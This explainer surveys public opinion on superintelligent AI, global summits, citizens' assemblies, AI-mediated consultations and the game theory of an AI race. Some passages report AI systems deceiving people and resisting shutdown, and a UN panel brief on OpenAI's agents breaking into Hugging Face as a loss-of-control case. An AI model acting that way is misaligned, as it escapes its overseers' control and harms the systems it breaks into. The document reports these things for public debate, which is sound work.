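Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI. It said that many AI researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take "months or even weeks", and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. This is a reasonable way to ask about something most people have never considered, but it means the 64% measures opinion after a short briefing. People who hear about superintelligence from a campaign advertisement or a company's chief executive will get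 different information.

The 64% is a fair summary of the survey, but Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the result in the press release. "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence," he said, according to Hardin. He counted everyone as an opponent of racing except the 5% who wanted developers to go as quickly as possible. That count includes people who had no opinion and about 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, which is roughly how companies are developing it now.

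Some later evidence points the same way. Just before the midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Opinion may also have hardened since Zhang (2019) described American support for developing high-level machine intelligence as mixed, even though the public already expected it to do more harm than good. The questions differ too much to measure any change.

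### Do people who know more worry more?

Bryson Gillette gave respondents a quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. This suggests that learning about AI makes people more cautious.

However, the knowledge quiz partly measures whether respondents had already heard the case for caution. Two of the things they had to recognise were that AI can deceive people and that it can act to prevent a shutdown, and anyone who follows the warnings about AI would do well on those items.

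People who described themselves as knowledgeable leaned the other way. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who work in AI. They may know something the rest of the public doesn't, or those who work in AI may favor their own industry. We can't assume that a better-informed public would agree with either the campaigners or the companies. Finding out would mean giving ordinary people time and balanced evidence, as a citizens' assembly does.

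### Beyond the United States

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents were shown pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Because each proposal combines these features, the researchers can work out how much each one affects people's choices. This is better than asking "Do you want AI to be safe?", because respondents may have to give up one thing to get another.

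| Country | Safety or innovation? | Rules from governments or companies? | International or national rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
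| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |

Across the seven countries, respondents chose safety-first proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation-first ones roughly 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps on the other two features were only about 3 points. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but by so little that chance could explain it.

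Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that citizens generally prefer international rules to national ones. But Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, and no agreement on superintelligence would work without those two countries. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to tell a pollster that someone other than their own government should make the rules. The researchers balanced the Indian sample by age, gender and education, which does not guarantee that it includes enough people from villages.

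Choosing "international" rules in an experiment is also much easier than accepting a treaty. A treaty on superintelligence might let foreign inspectors into American data centres or require a country to give up a lead, and people choosing a proposal labelled "international" aren't asked about either. An older American poll has the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute reported that 67% of respondents supported international regulation of AI, but 21% had heard "nothing at all" about AI and another 27% "not much". Supporters who had heard so little were probably endorsing international cooperation in general.

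Military AI would be one subject of any serious agreement between rivals. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) uses a survey of 9,000 people that Ipsos conducted in January 2026 in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. The survey covered six military uses of AI, from systems that advise a human commander to systems that kill without human approval. Systems that kill without human approval had the least support in every country. People were much more willing to accept the other uses.

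The researchers had expected people who see AI as risky to oppose its military use, but found that these people were more likely to support it. They suggest that some people may see military AI as both dangerous and necessary. The survey can't establish cause and effect, but the finding is consistent with the worry that warnings about AI can encourage a race.

Many Russians also worry about losing control of AI. Russian Field, a polling company, and the science site Naked Science asked 1,800 Russian adults online in early November whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% called them definitely justified and 41% somewhat justified. The newspaper gives the total as "more than 60%", but the two figures add up to 59%. Russians over 60 were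 the most worried, at 68%, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the AP-NORC poll, younger Americans were more concerned than older ones.

The two multi-country studies cover AI at work, in policing and in war, so a diplomat can't learn from them how many people in China or India would support a ban on superintelligence. The Russian question is more relevant, but someone who thinks the fear is justified might want a ban, stricter testing or a Russian system that stays under Russian control.

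### What if China keeps going?

Americans give different answers about slowing down AI depending on how pollsters mention China. In December 2025, Fox News' pollsters asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage risks to the United States, and developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose careful development, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Yet in the September poll by CBS News, most people said the United States must develop AI faster than China, even though most also wanted to slow AI down.

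Some opinions may have changed in those nine months, but the difference between the questions could explain the results without any such change. Fox News made people choose between a slower pace and a lead over China, while CBS let them ask for both without having to work out how a government could provide them. A government could do so if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough that the US could slow down and still be ahead.

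Many Americans don't think their country is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) is based on a June survey of 3,488 adults. Thirty-six per cent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called them about equal and 33% were not sure. Amodei, by contrast, estimates that American developers are ahead by up to a year. So a question about "staying ahead" may puzzle the third of Americans who think their country is behind.

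Beating China also matters less to Americans than politicians often assume. Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence", and 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Leadership was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. The age gap was wider, with 56% of people over 65 and 26% of adults under 30 giving those answers. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, while slightly less than half said the same of competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she didn't accept the argument that "they're doing it, so we have to do it", according to Fortune.

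None of these answers shows how many Americans would still support a slowdown if China refused to join. A respondent to the Fox News poll might take a "careful" approach to mean a month of extra safety tests, which would hardly affect the race. A better question would state the sacrifice, such as "Should the United States delay its most powerful models for a year if that meant China would have better ones?"

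### Who should be in charge?

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a Bryson Gillette survey that asked U.S. adults who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations ranked first, closely followed by national regulatory agencies, then independent scientific organisations and, in fourth place, the companies developing AI. About half of the adults chose some kind of scientific organisation.

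In the Fox News poll two months later, voters most often chose the technology industry to oversee AI (28%), followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%), while about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. Those answers account for nearly everybody, and none of them is a scientific body. People who wanted scientists in charge had to pick someone else, and some apparently preferred engineers to politicians.

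That would fit other polls on trust in politicians. In October, 49% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% preferred the Democrats and 19% the Republicans, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a report on a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. If voters distrust both Congress and the companies, an independent regulator may be the arrangement they would accept most readily. But who should oversee AI is a separate question from who should build it. A voter who wants scientists to set the rules may still expect Google to train the models, or may want a public laboratory to do it.

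### Two majorities on extinction

Small changes in the wording of a poll question can turn a majority into a minority. On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Two weeks later, in the ABC poll of 2,545 adults, 33% said that the growth of AI brought a high risk of human extinction. A newspaper could accurately report either that most Americans worry that AI might end humanity or that most see no high risk of it.

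Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, like the median AI researcher in the survey Aaron Scher cited, would surely tell Quinnipiac's interviewer that she was concerned. The ABC pollsters asked about extinction alongside other dangers, including hacking and job losses. If she thinks those are almost certain, 10% may not seem high by comparison. She could therefore be among Quinnipiac's 73% but not ABC's 33%, without having changed her mind. If both polls are accurate, at least 40% of Americans are in the first group but not the second.

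The Quinnipiac figure is more relevant to the argument about consent, which does not depend on a high risk. The smaller figure may be a better guide to how people will vote, since voters will weigh a danger they consider remote against concerns like rent and hospital bills.

Whoever pays for a poll often chooses the wording, and usually wants a particular answer. The AI Policy Institute, which publishes many polls on the subject, says in *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US* that its "core mission is to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI. Advocacy groups can still run honest polls, but they are more likely to ask questions they expect to get favourable answers to, and to publicise the results they like. When Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults about pausing some AI research, it found slightly less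 support than an earlier YouGov poll had, and thought its more neutral wording might be the reason. AP-NORC, Pew and Fox News' pollsters, which are not advocacy groups, also found that people want a slower pace of AI development.

### How much does it matter to them?

Salience is how much weight people give an issue compared with others, and ordinary poll questions about AI hardly measure it. In the 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, 70% wanted the government to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, but 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. These answers are consistent, just as people can want inspectors to check lifts but seldom think about lifts when they vote.

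Americans have since become more worried. In December 2025, 63% of voters told Fox News pollsters that they were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. The share who think the government isn't doing enough to regulate it rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). By May, 77% of voters called federal regulation of AI extremely or very urgent, according to Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

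People can call many issues urgent in one interview, so their answers don't show which issue would decide their vote. Pollsters can better measure how much AI matters to people by asking them to name the country's most important problem without suggesting answers, or to rank AI against inflation and health care. The NBC exit poll in November comes closer to measuring AI's effect on votes because it asked people who had just voted, but it combined AI with data centres.

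Few of the questions tested whether people would accept personal losses for the sake of caution. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% said that companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Respondents could take "slower progress" to be painless and to affect only the companies. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 64% considered the danger of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways a good reason not to. Respondents rated the two reasons separately, so the results don't show how many would accept a later cure for a parent's illness in exchange for a safer system, or a smaller pension because technology shares had fallen.

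Wanting caution also doesn't mean agreeing on a policy. In the same survey, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. The first policy lets development continue and the second stops it, but at least 37% of respondents must have supported both, since the figures add up to 137%. They probably meant that they wanted someone to be careful. A senator who wants to license the largest training runs and one who wants to halt them could each cite this survey to claim the support of most Americans.

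## How could the world hold such a discussion?

Polls record people's opinions without making them choose between policies, so the same Americans can support both regulated development and an immediate pause. To learn what people would choose, someone has to bring them or their representatives together, give them evidence and ask them to reach a decision. Governments have tried this at summits and at the UN. Some political theorists prefer citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot to mirror a population. Several AI companies have consulted people online.

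| Form | Who takes part | Who sets the agenda | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks between governments | Ministers and diplomats, with companies and campaigners as guests | The host country or the UN's member states | Nobody, unless governments agree to a binding text |
| Citizens' assemblies | Residents drawn by lot | Whoever commissions the assembly | The commissioning body, if it promised to |
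| Online consultation | Users of a platform, or people the organisers recruit | The organisers, often an AI company | Nobody, though the organisers may choose to |

### Talks between governments

Britain hosted the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below limits they set themselves. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, ended with another voluntary declaration,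 largely about spreading AI's benefits.

The promises companies made at the Seoul summit came closest to constraining developers because they concern when to stop, but each company chose its own stopping point. The host has a large say in what a summit discusses. According to CCG Delhi's *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits*, outside groups have influenced the agenda and results more at some summits than at others.

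The UN is open to every state. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. The Dialogue has no power to make rules. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to "share best practices and lessons learned" and to help close digital divides.

More than 3,000 people came to the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against two days of scripted national statements and proposed several documents for the first two Dialogues to produce, including a framework on access to AI. The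 Geneva meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, who saw four areas of "emerging convergence". One was that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks. Another, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, was that gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop AI and benefit from it.

Nobody in Geneva proposed a moratorium on AI research, according to Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026). The concentration of computing power may help explain why. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries. A minister whose country has few chips and no frontier developer may well care more about getting access to AI than about stopping it.

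The scientific panel has been blunter. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes the other co-chair, Maria Ressa, as saying that the panel has 40 members from 37 countries and includes a finding only if it has broad scientific consensus. The panel's preliminary report went to all 193 member states a week before the Dialogue.

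On 21 September the panel published a brief on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the UN's summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), loss of control needs an AI system with a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it to. The panel found all three in the July attack. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat uncertainty as evidence of safety. The brief took ten weeks, which is quick for 40 scientists who need broad agreement. However, the panel can only assess evidence, and governments are free to ignore its conclusions.

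World leaders were in New York that week for the General Assembly. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The next day Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) gives this account and was written for the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for such attention and welcomed it. The 22 countries are about 11% of the UN's members, and the United States and China hold their most important AI talks with each other.

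### How a citizens' assembly works

Organisers of citizens' assemblies differ on details, but usually follow four steps:

1. **Selection by lot.** They invite a large random sample of people, then draw members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population on things like age, sex, education and region.
2. **Briefing.** Members read background material and question experts who disagree with one another. A separate committee often checks that the evidence is balanced.
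3. **Deliberation.** Members discuss the evidence in small groups, with a facilitator who stops the confident ones from doing all the talking, and draft recommendations.
4. **Voting.** The whole assembly votes on each recommendation, often by secret ballot, and publishes the results with its reasons.

Taiwan used a version of this in 2024 against deepfake advertisements, in which scammers impersonate well-known people. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, says the organisers texted 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people, who met in tables of ten. An idea went forward only if its author could convince the other nine people at the table, Tang says. An AI model then combined the proposals from 44 rooms into one package, which 85% of the members supported and the rest said they could live with. By Tang's account, several parties backed the package in the legislature, and impersonation advertisements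 fell by 94% within a year. Tang helped run the project and offers no comparison showing how much of the fall it caused. But the case does show that an assembly's proposals can reach a legislature within months of the first text messages, though on a problem that almost everybody wanted solved.

Americans have tried the method on AI too. Forty randomly chosen residents of 21 states spent eight days discussing high-risk AI by videoconference, as the organisers explain in *Public participation is essential to decide the future of AI* (Tech Policy Press).

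A world assembly is much harder to arrange, but one has already met. The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate picked points on the map at random, weighted by population. Local partners found volunteers near each point, and a second lottery chose 100 members from among them. The members heard evidence and deliberated online, with interpreters, and wrote a people's declaration for the sustainable future of the Earth. UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised the project, and the organisers presented the declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The declaration had no effect, as Internazionale concedes in an article that admires the assembly and blames politicians for the outcome. The politicians had not asked for the declaration, so they could ignore it without consequences.

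### An assembly as a witness

Hélène Landemore and Tang propose a more ambitious role for a world assembly, as a witness to whether AI companies are keeping to an agreed pace. They think laboratories and governments would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same, but lack that assurance. Outside evaluators could report on each company's pace. However, the companies engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government has little reason to believe the reports. Landemore and Tang argue that pacing needs a witness who is credible to every side, and that an independent assembly reflecting humanity's diversity could fill that role.

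A jury is the closest familiar comparison to an assembly. Jurors listen to experts argue about DNA tests they couldn't run themselves, and they gain nothing from either verdict. An assembly could not inspect a data centre, so it would have to rely on inspectors and judge their findings independently. To do that, it would need to see what the inspectors saw. Anthropic let a few METR researchers see such material, but kept much of it out of their published report. It is hard to imagine the company, or the Pentagon, showing the same material to several hundred strangers from around the world.

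The proposal also gives the assembly two tasks: setting a pace for AI and confirming that laboratories keep to it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear, partly because they can do this slowly and without diagnosing a technical emergency. Setting a pace is largely a judgement of that sort. But whether a Chinese or American laboratory has kept to the pace is a question of fact, which the assembly would have to settle quickly, on evidence that one side would probably dispute.

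### Asking people online

Assemblies are slow, and Landemore accepts that there may not be time for a proper global one. Her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposes starting with the AI companies' own chatbots. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February, and no government or broadcaster has ever had two-way contact with so many people. The chatbots would ask users what AI should do for them, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. AI models would then turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. People would later discuss and correct the draft together online. Assemblies and referendums in individual countries would follow if time allowed, and a final world assembly, which she thinks the UN should convene, could approve or replace the text.

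Companies have tried parts of this. In 2023 OpenAI offered ten "democratic inputs" grants and drew nearly 1,000 applicants. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, in small online groups, to discuss bullying in virtual reality. It later held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 participants.

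Anthropic went furthest in using the answers. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, to collect principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans. Anthropic trained a model on those principles, and its answers were less biased in some areas than those of the company's standard model. The nonprofit has since run a series of Global Dialogues, asking people in dozens of countries about AI. But companies that consult the public voluntarily can also stop. When Anthropic wrote a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, a small internal team drafted it with advice from outside experts and from Claude, and the public had no part in it.

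The newest idea is to let AI represent people in the discussion. In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this with 746 Americans recruited to match the population on age, gender, race and party. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. Participants had to divide a budget among four priorities on an AI topic. On privacy, for example, they could fund limits on government surveillance or rules on consent for the use of personal data. Each person tried three methods in random order:

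- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other members of the public.
- With a "pluralistic agent", an AI agent interviewed the participant and then debated on the participant's behalf.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without any debate.

Participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at an average of 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for agents and 6.1 for the single AI. They rated agents about as fair as speaking for themselves.

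The researchers also measured how far people changed their minds by adding up the changes to a participant's four budget shares and halving the total. Someone who moves from 40, 30, 20 and 10% to 30, 30, 25 and 15% has changed by 10 points, because a tenth of the money has moved. The average change was 15.4 points after people discussed the budget directly and 13.9 after an agent discussed it on their behalf. It isn't clear how much of this change the discussion produced, because some people would have given different numbers the second time anyway, and the experiment had no group that filled in the budget twice without a discussion.

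None of the participants debated with another person, either. When asked whether they would prefer an agent or a direct discussion with other people, they were evenly split.

A separate test used nearly 6,000 simulated debates to find out what gives an agent influence. Agents told to write longer messages or cooperate less pulled the final budget towards their own side, as did agents that spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the other four models. In a real consultation, people who wrote better instructions or could pay for a better model might get more of what they wanted. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. Habermolt, a similar system built in Singapore, lets users read and correct what their agent said, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*. Being able to make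 corrections protects users from being misquoted, but not from being outargued by someone else's agent.

In an earlier trial, agents wrote policy statements in ordinary prose and agreed at the first opportunity in all 1,000 debates. Real disagreement appeared only when the researchers made them divide a fixed budget. The co-chairs' summary from Geneva reads like one of those prose statements, and a global consultation that asks people for principles would probably get similar answers.

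### Are the participants representative?

Government delegations represent states, many of which do not hold free elections. An assembly chosen by lot would in principle represent the world's people better, but the makeup of a small one depends heavily on chance. Germany, with about 1% of the world's people, would have no member in more than a third of random draws of 100. If 55% of humanity would support a ban on superintelligence after hearing the evidence, roughly one assembly of 100 in five would still fail to produce a majority for it. An assembly of 1,000 would almost always produce that majority, though it would cost much more to run. Assemblies of either size would still be biased because some people decline the invitation.

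People who take part in online consultations may not represent the public, however many of them there are. Suppose that half of humanity wants to stop superintelligence but only a fifth of ChatGPT's users do. A survey of all 900 million users would still put support at 20%. Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries in one week of 2025, but all of them already used Claude. The models that summarise the answers can also bias the results. Landemore cites an investigation in which The Economist compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's and less varied than human views.

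She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of throwing them away. This argument works for a document people have time to amend. Women in many countries waited more than a century for the correction, but people who miss a consultation on superintelligence may not get another chance. Her better answer is to publish results by region, so that disagreements stay visible, and to let slower assemblies overrule the quick draft.

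Lotteries also face an objection in principle, because everyone who isn't chosen loses their say. *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's latest book in The Nation, accuses her of trying to rescue democracy "by wringing the democracy out of it". The charge has some force against the book, which proposes replacing elected politicians. But a world assembly wouldn't replace any election, because nobody elects a world government.

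### Can people in authoritarian states speak freely?

An assembly of 100 that mirrored the world would include about 17 people from China. They and everyone who read the results would know that the Chinese government might be watching. Secret ballots and false names can hide a member's views from the rest of the room, but they offer less protection from a state that controls the telephone network. Chinese people who live abroad could take these members' places and speak more freely, but it would then be harder to claim that the assembly mirrors China.

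Landemore's August plan does not address this problem, and relying on chatbots makes it worse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. She invites Chinese technology leaders to help, but they would ask their questions under Beijing's rules.

One answer is that people can still give useful opinions on some subjects when they cannot speak freely on others. A woman in Chengdu may be unable to criticise the Communist Party but quite able to say whether she wants a machine to make her father's medical decisions. This answer is reasonable for a consultation about everyday uses of AI. It is much weaker for an assembly meant to confirm what laboratories are doing, because if Chinese members confirmed that a Chinese laboratory had slowed down, officials in Washington would assume the members had been told to say so.

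Talks between governments avoid the difficulty but leave the public out. A Chinese diplomat openly speaks for the Chinese government, and a treaty needs that government's consent whatever its citizens think.

### Does anyone have to act on the result?

When Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents to study the risks. Its members, who included a nurse, a nun and an engineer, listened to months of evidence and recommended safeguards but no ban, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026). City officials had appointed the board and had legal power over the building, so they could act on the board's advice. No public authority has similar power over every frontier AI developer.

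National citizens' assemblies have fared differently depending on who made the final decision. Irish assemblies recommended legalising same-sex marriage and abortion, and the government put both questions to referendums, which passed. In France, 150 citizens proposed climate measures that parliament then weakened considerably, according to the forum post *Can democracy be improved with random selection*. The Irish results were very hard for politicians to weaken because the whole electorate had made the decision.

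Landemore compares her proposed constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She adds that states refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to chips. Those penalties would matter, but someone has to impose them, and the president of the country with the most control over AI chips rejected international governance in September. A norm that develops slowly is also little help if superintelligence is a few years away.

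Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a way to give a small assembly some power without new international law. One hundred Americans chosen by lot would have a three-month briefing and then serve for two years. They would select three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public. A developer could ignore all three, but it would then lose access to federal contracts that require one. The assembly would have real influence over how American models behave, but none over whether anyone builds superintelligence or over developers that don't want the US government as a customer.

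Others want to connect assemblies to the talks governments already hold. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) calls for a permanent "citizens' track" linking local and international deliberation to global forums. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* suggests the next AI summit, due in Geneva in 2027, as one possible place to try it. To avoid the fate of the 2021 climate declaration, the citizens' track would need some governments to promise, before the assembly meets, to answer each recommendation publicly and say which ones they will put to a vote.

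## Why do others say the race cannot be stopped?

Even if a citizens' assembly deliberated for months and every government promised to respond, it might not slow a single AI laboratory, because each developer and state may be afraid to hold back alone. People who think this fear will decide the outcome usually argue, "If we don't build it, they will." That argument depends on several claims about the prize, the rivals and the technology, some stronger than others.

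### The case for inevitability

The prize for winning the race is very large. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, cites estimates that AI could be worth $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year, around a fifth of what the world now produces. The military advantage could matter more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind".

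Rivals also can't trust each other to give up the power that advanced AI could bring. Aschenbrenner expected fear of the technology to drive rivals further apart, because a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see how much power is at stake and want it more.

Cheating would be hard to detect and perhaps impossible to punish. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide, because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligent system is the same act as "firing" it. If a rival builds one in secret and keeps control of it, nobody could retaliate. Ash concludes that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Both men's arguments appear in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post that tries to refute them.

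Finally, the knowledge needed to build advanced AI spreads. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When many groups can each act alone, the least cautious one may decide for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each of the 72 projects had only a 2% chance of going ahead despite the risks, the chance that at least one did would be about 77%. Most of those projects could never afford the chips, but the risk still grows with the number that can.

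If all this is right, a country that holds back doesn't prevent superintelligence. It only changes who builds it.

### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, President Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he was answering Amodei's call for pacing, and that he also dismissed the companies' warnings as "a hoax". These are separate reasons to refuse a slowdown. If he feared a Chinese victory but believed in the danger, he might accept a slowdown that applied to China too, but a president who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to want one.

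David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told frightened companies to slow down on their own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would keep out newer competitors. His advice fits badly with Trump's slogan, since an American company that slowed down would give up some of the lead Trump wants to protect. Jensen Huang, whose firm Nvidia sells chips to most of the competing companies, also calls the risks overblown.

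China's published policy gives other reasons. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others from doing so. From that position, a slowdown proposed by the leading American companies, while the US restricts China's access to chips, looks like a plan to keep China in second place. The Chinese government also wants the growth AI could bring. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

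These are objections to an unequal slowdown and to a slowdown in the use of AI. They leave some room for a limit on superintelligence that applies equally to both countries. In a speech, Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, though outsiders can't easily tell how much weight he gives it. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced model. If so, China would lose less from a limit on frontier training than Americans tend to assume.

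### Is slowing down also wrong?

Some opponents of a slowdown would reject it even if it were feasible, because of what people would lose by waiting. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at AI Impacts, lists several such arguments in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), although she favours slowing down herself. Advanced AI might protect humanity from other catastrophes. It might also help people live far longer, and some people alive today would miss out if it were delayed. Grace also gives an example of the harm caution can do. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

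The benefits of superintelligence make slowing down wrong only if an extra year adds almost no safety, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. But if that year also cut the chance that superintelligence kills all eight billion people by 0.4 percentage points, it would save 32 million lives in expectation. Some people do think a year would add less safety than that, usually because they consider the danger tiny or expect safety researchers to waste the time. Amodei does not think so, though he expects the benefits to be enormous.

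### A game for two players

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, makes it easier to see where the inevitability argument could fail. Suppose two states each choose whether to pace or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show how good each outcome is for them:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You pace** | You get 4, rival gets 4 | You get 0, rival gets 5 |
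| **You race** | You get 5, rival gets 0 | You get 2, rival gets 2 |

If its rival paces, a state gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better either way, and the rival reasons identically, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 4 each. Trust can't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because even a state that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing.

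If both states come to believe that racing alone might well destroy the winner too, a lone racer's payoff falls from 5 to 3. Each state still does best to race if the other races, but if the other paces, it now does better to pace as well, for a payoff of 4. The game is then a stag hunt, which has two stable outcomes. Either both states pace, or both race because each expects the other to.

Pacing is the better choice for a state only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will pace too. If *p* is the chance that the rival paces, pacing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Pacing is better when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, so *p* must be greater than 2/3.

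### What could debate change in the game?

Public debate could change the payoffs by persuading leaders that a lone racer might lose everything, which would turn the first game into the second. In the second game, debate could also build trust. If a treaty campaign, an open vote or a public promise raises the chance that the rival paces from 50% to 80%, the expected payoff becomes 3.2 for pacing and 2.8 for racing.

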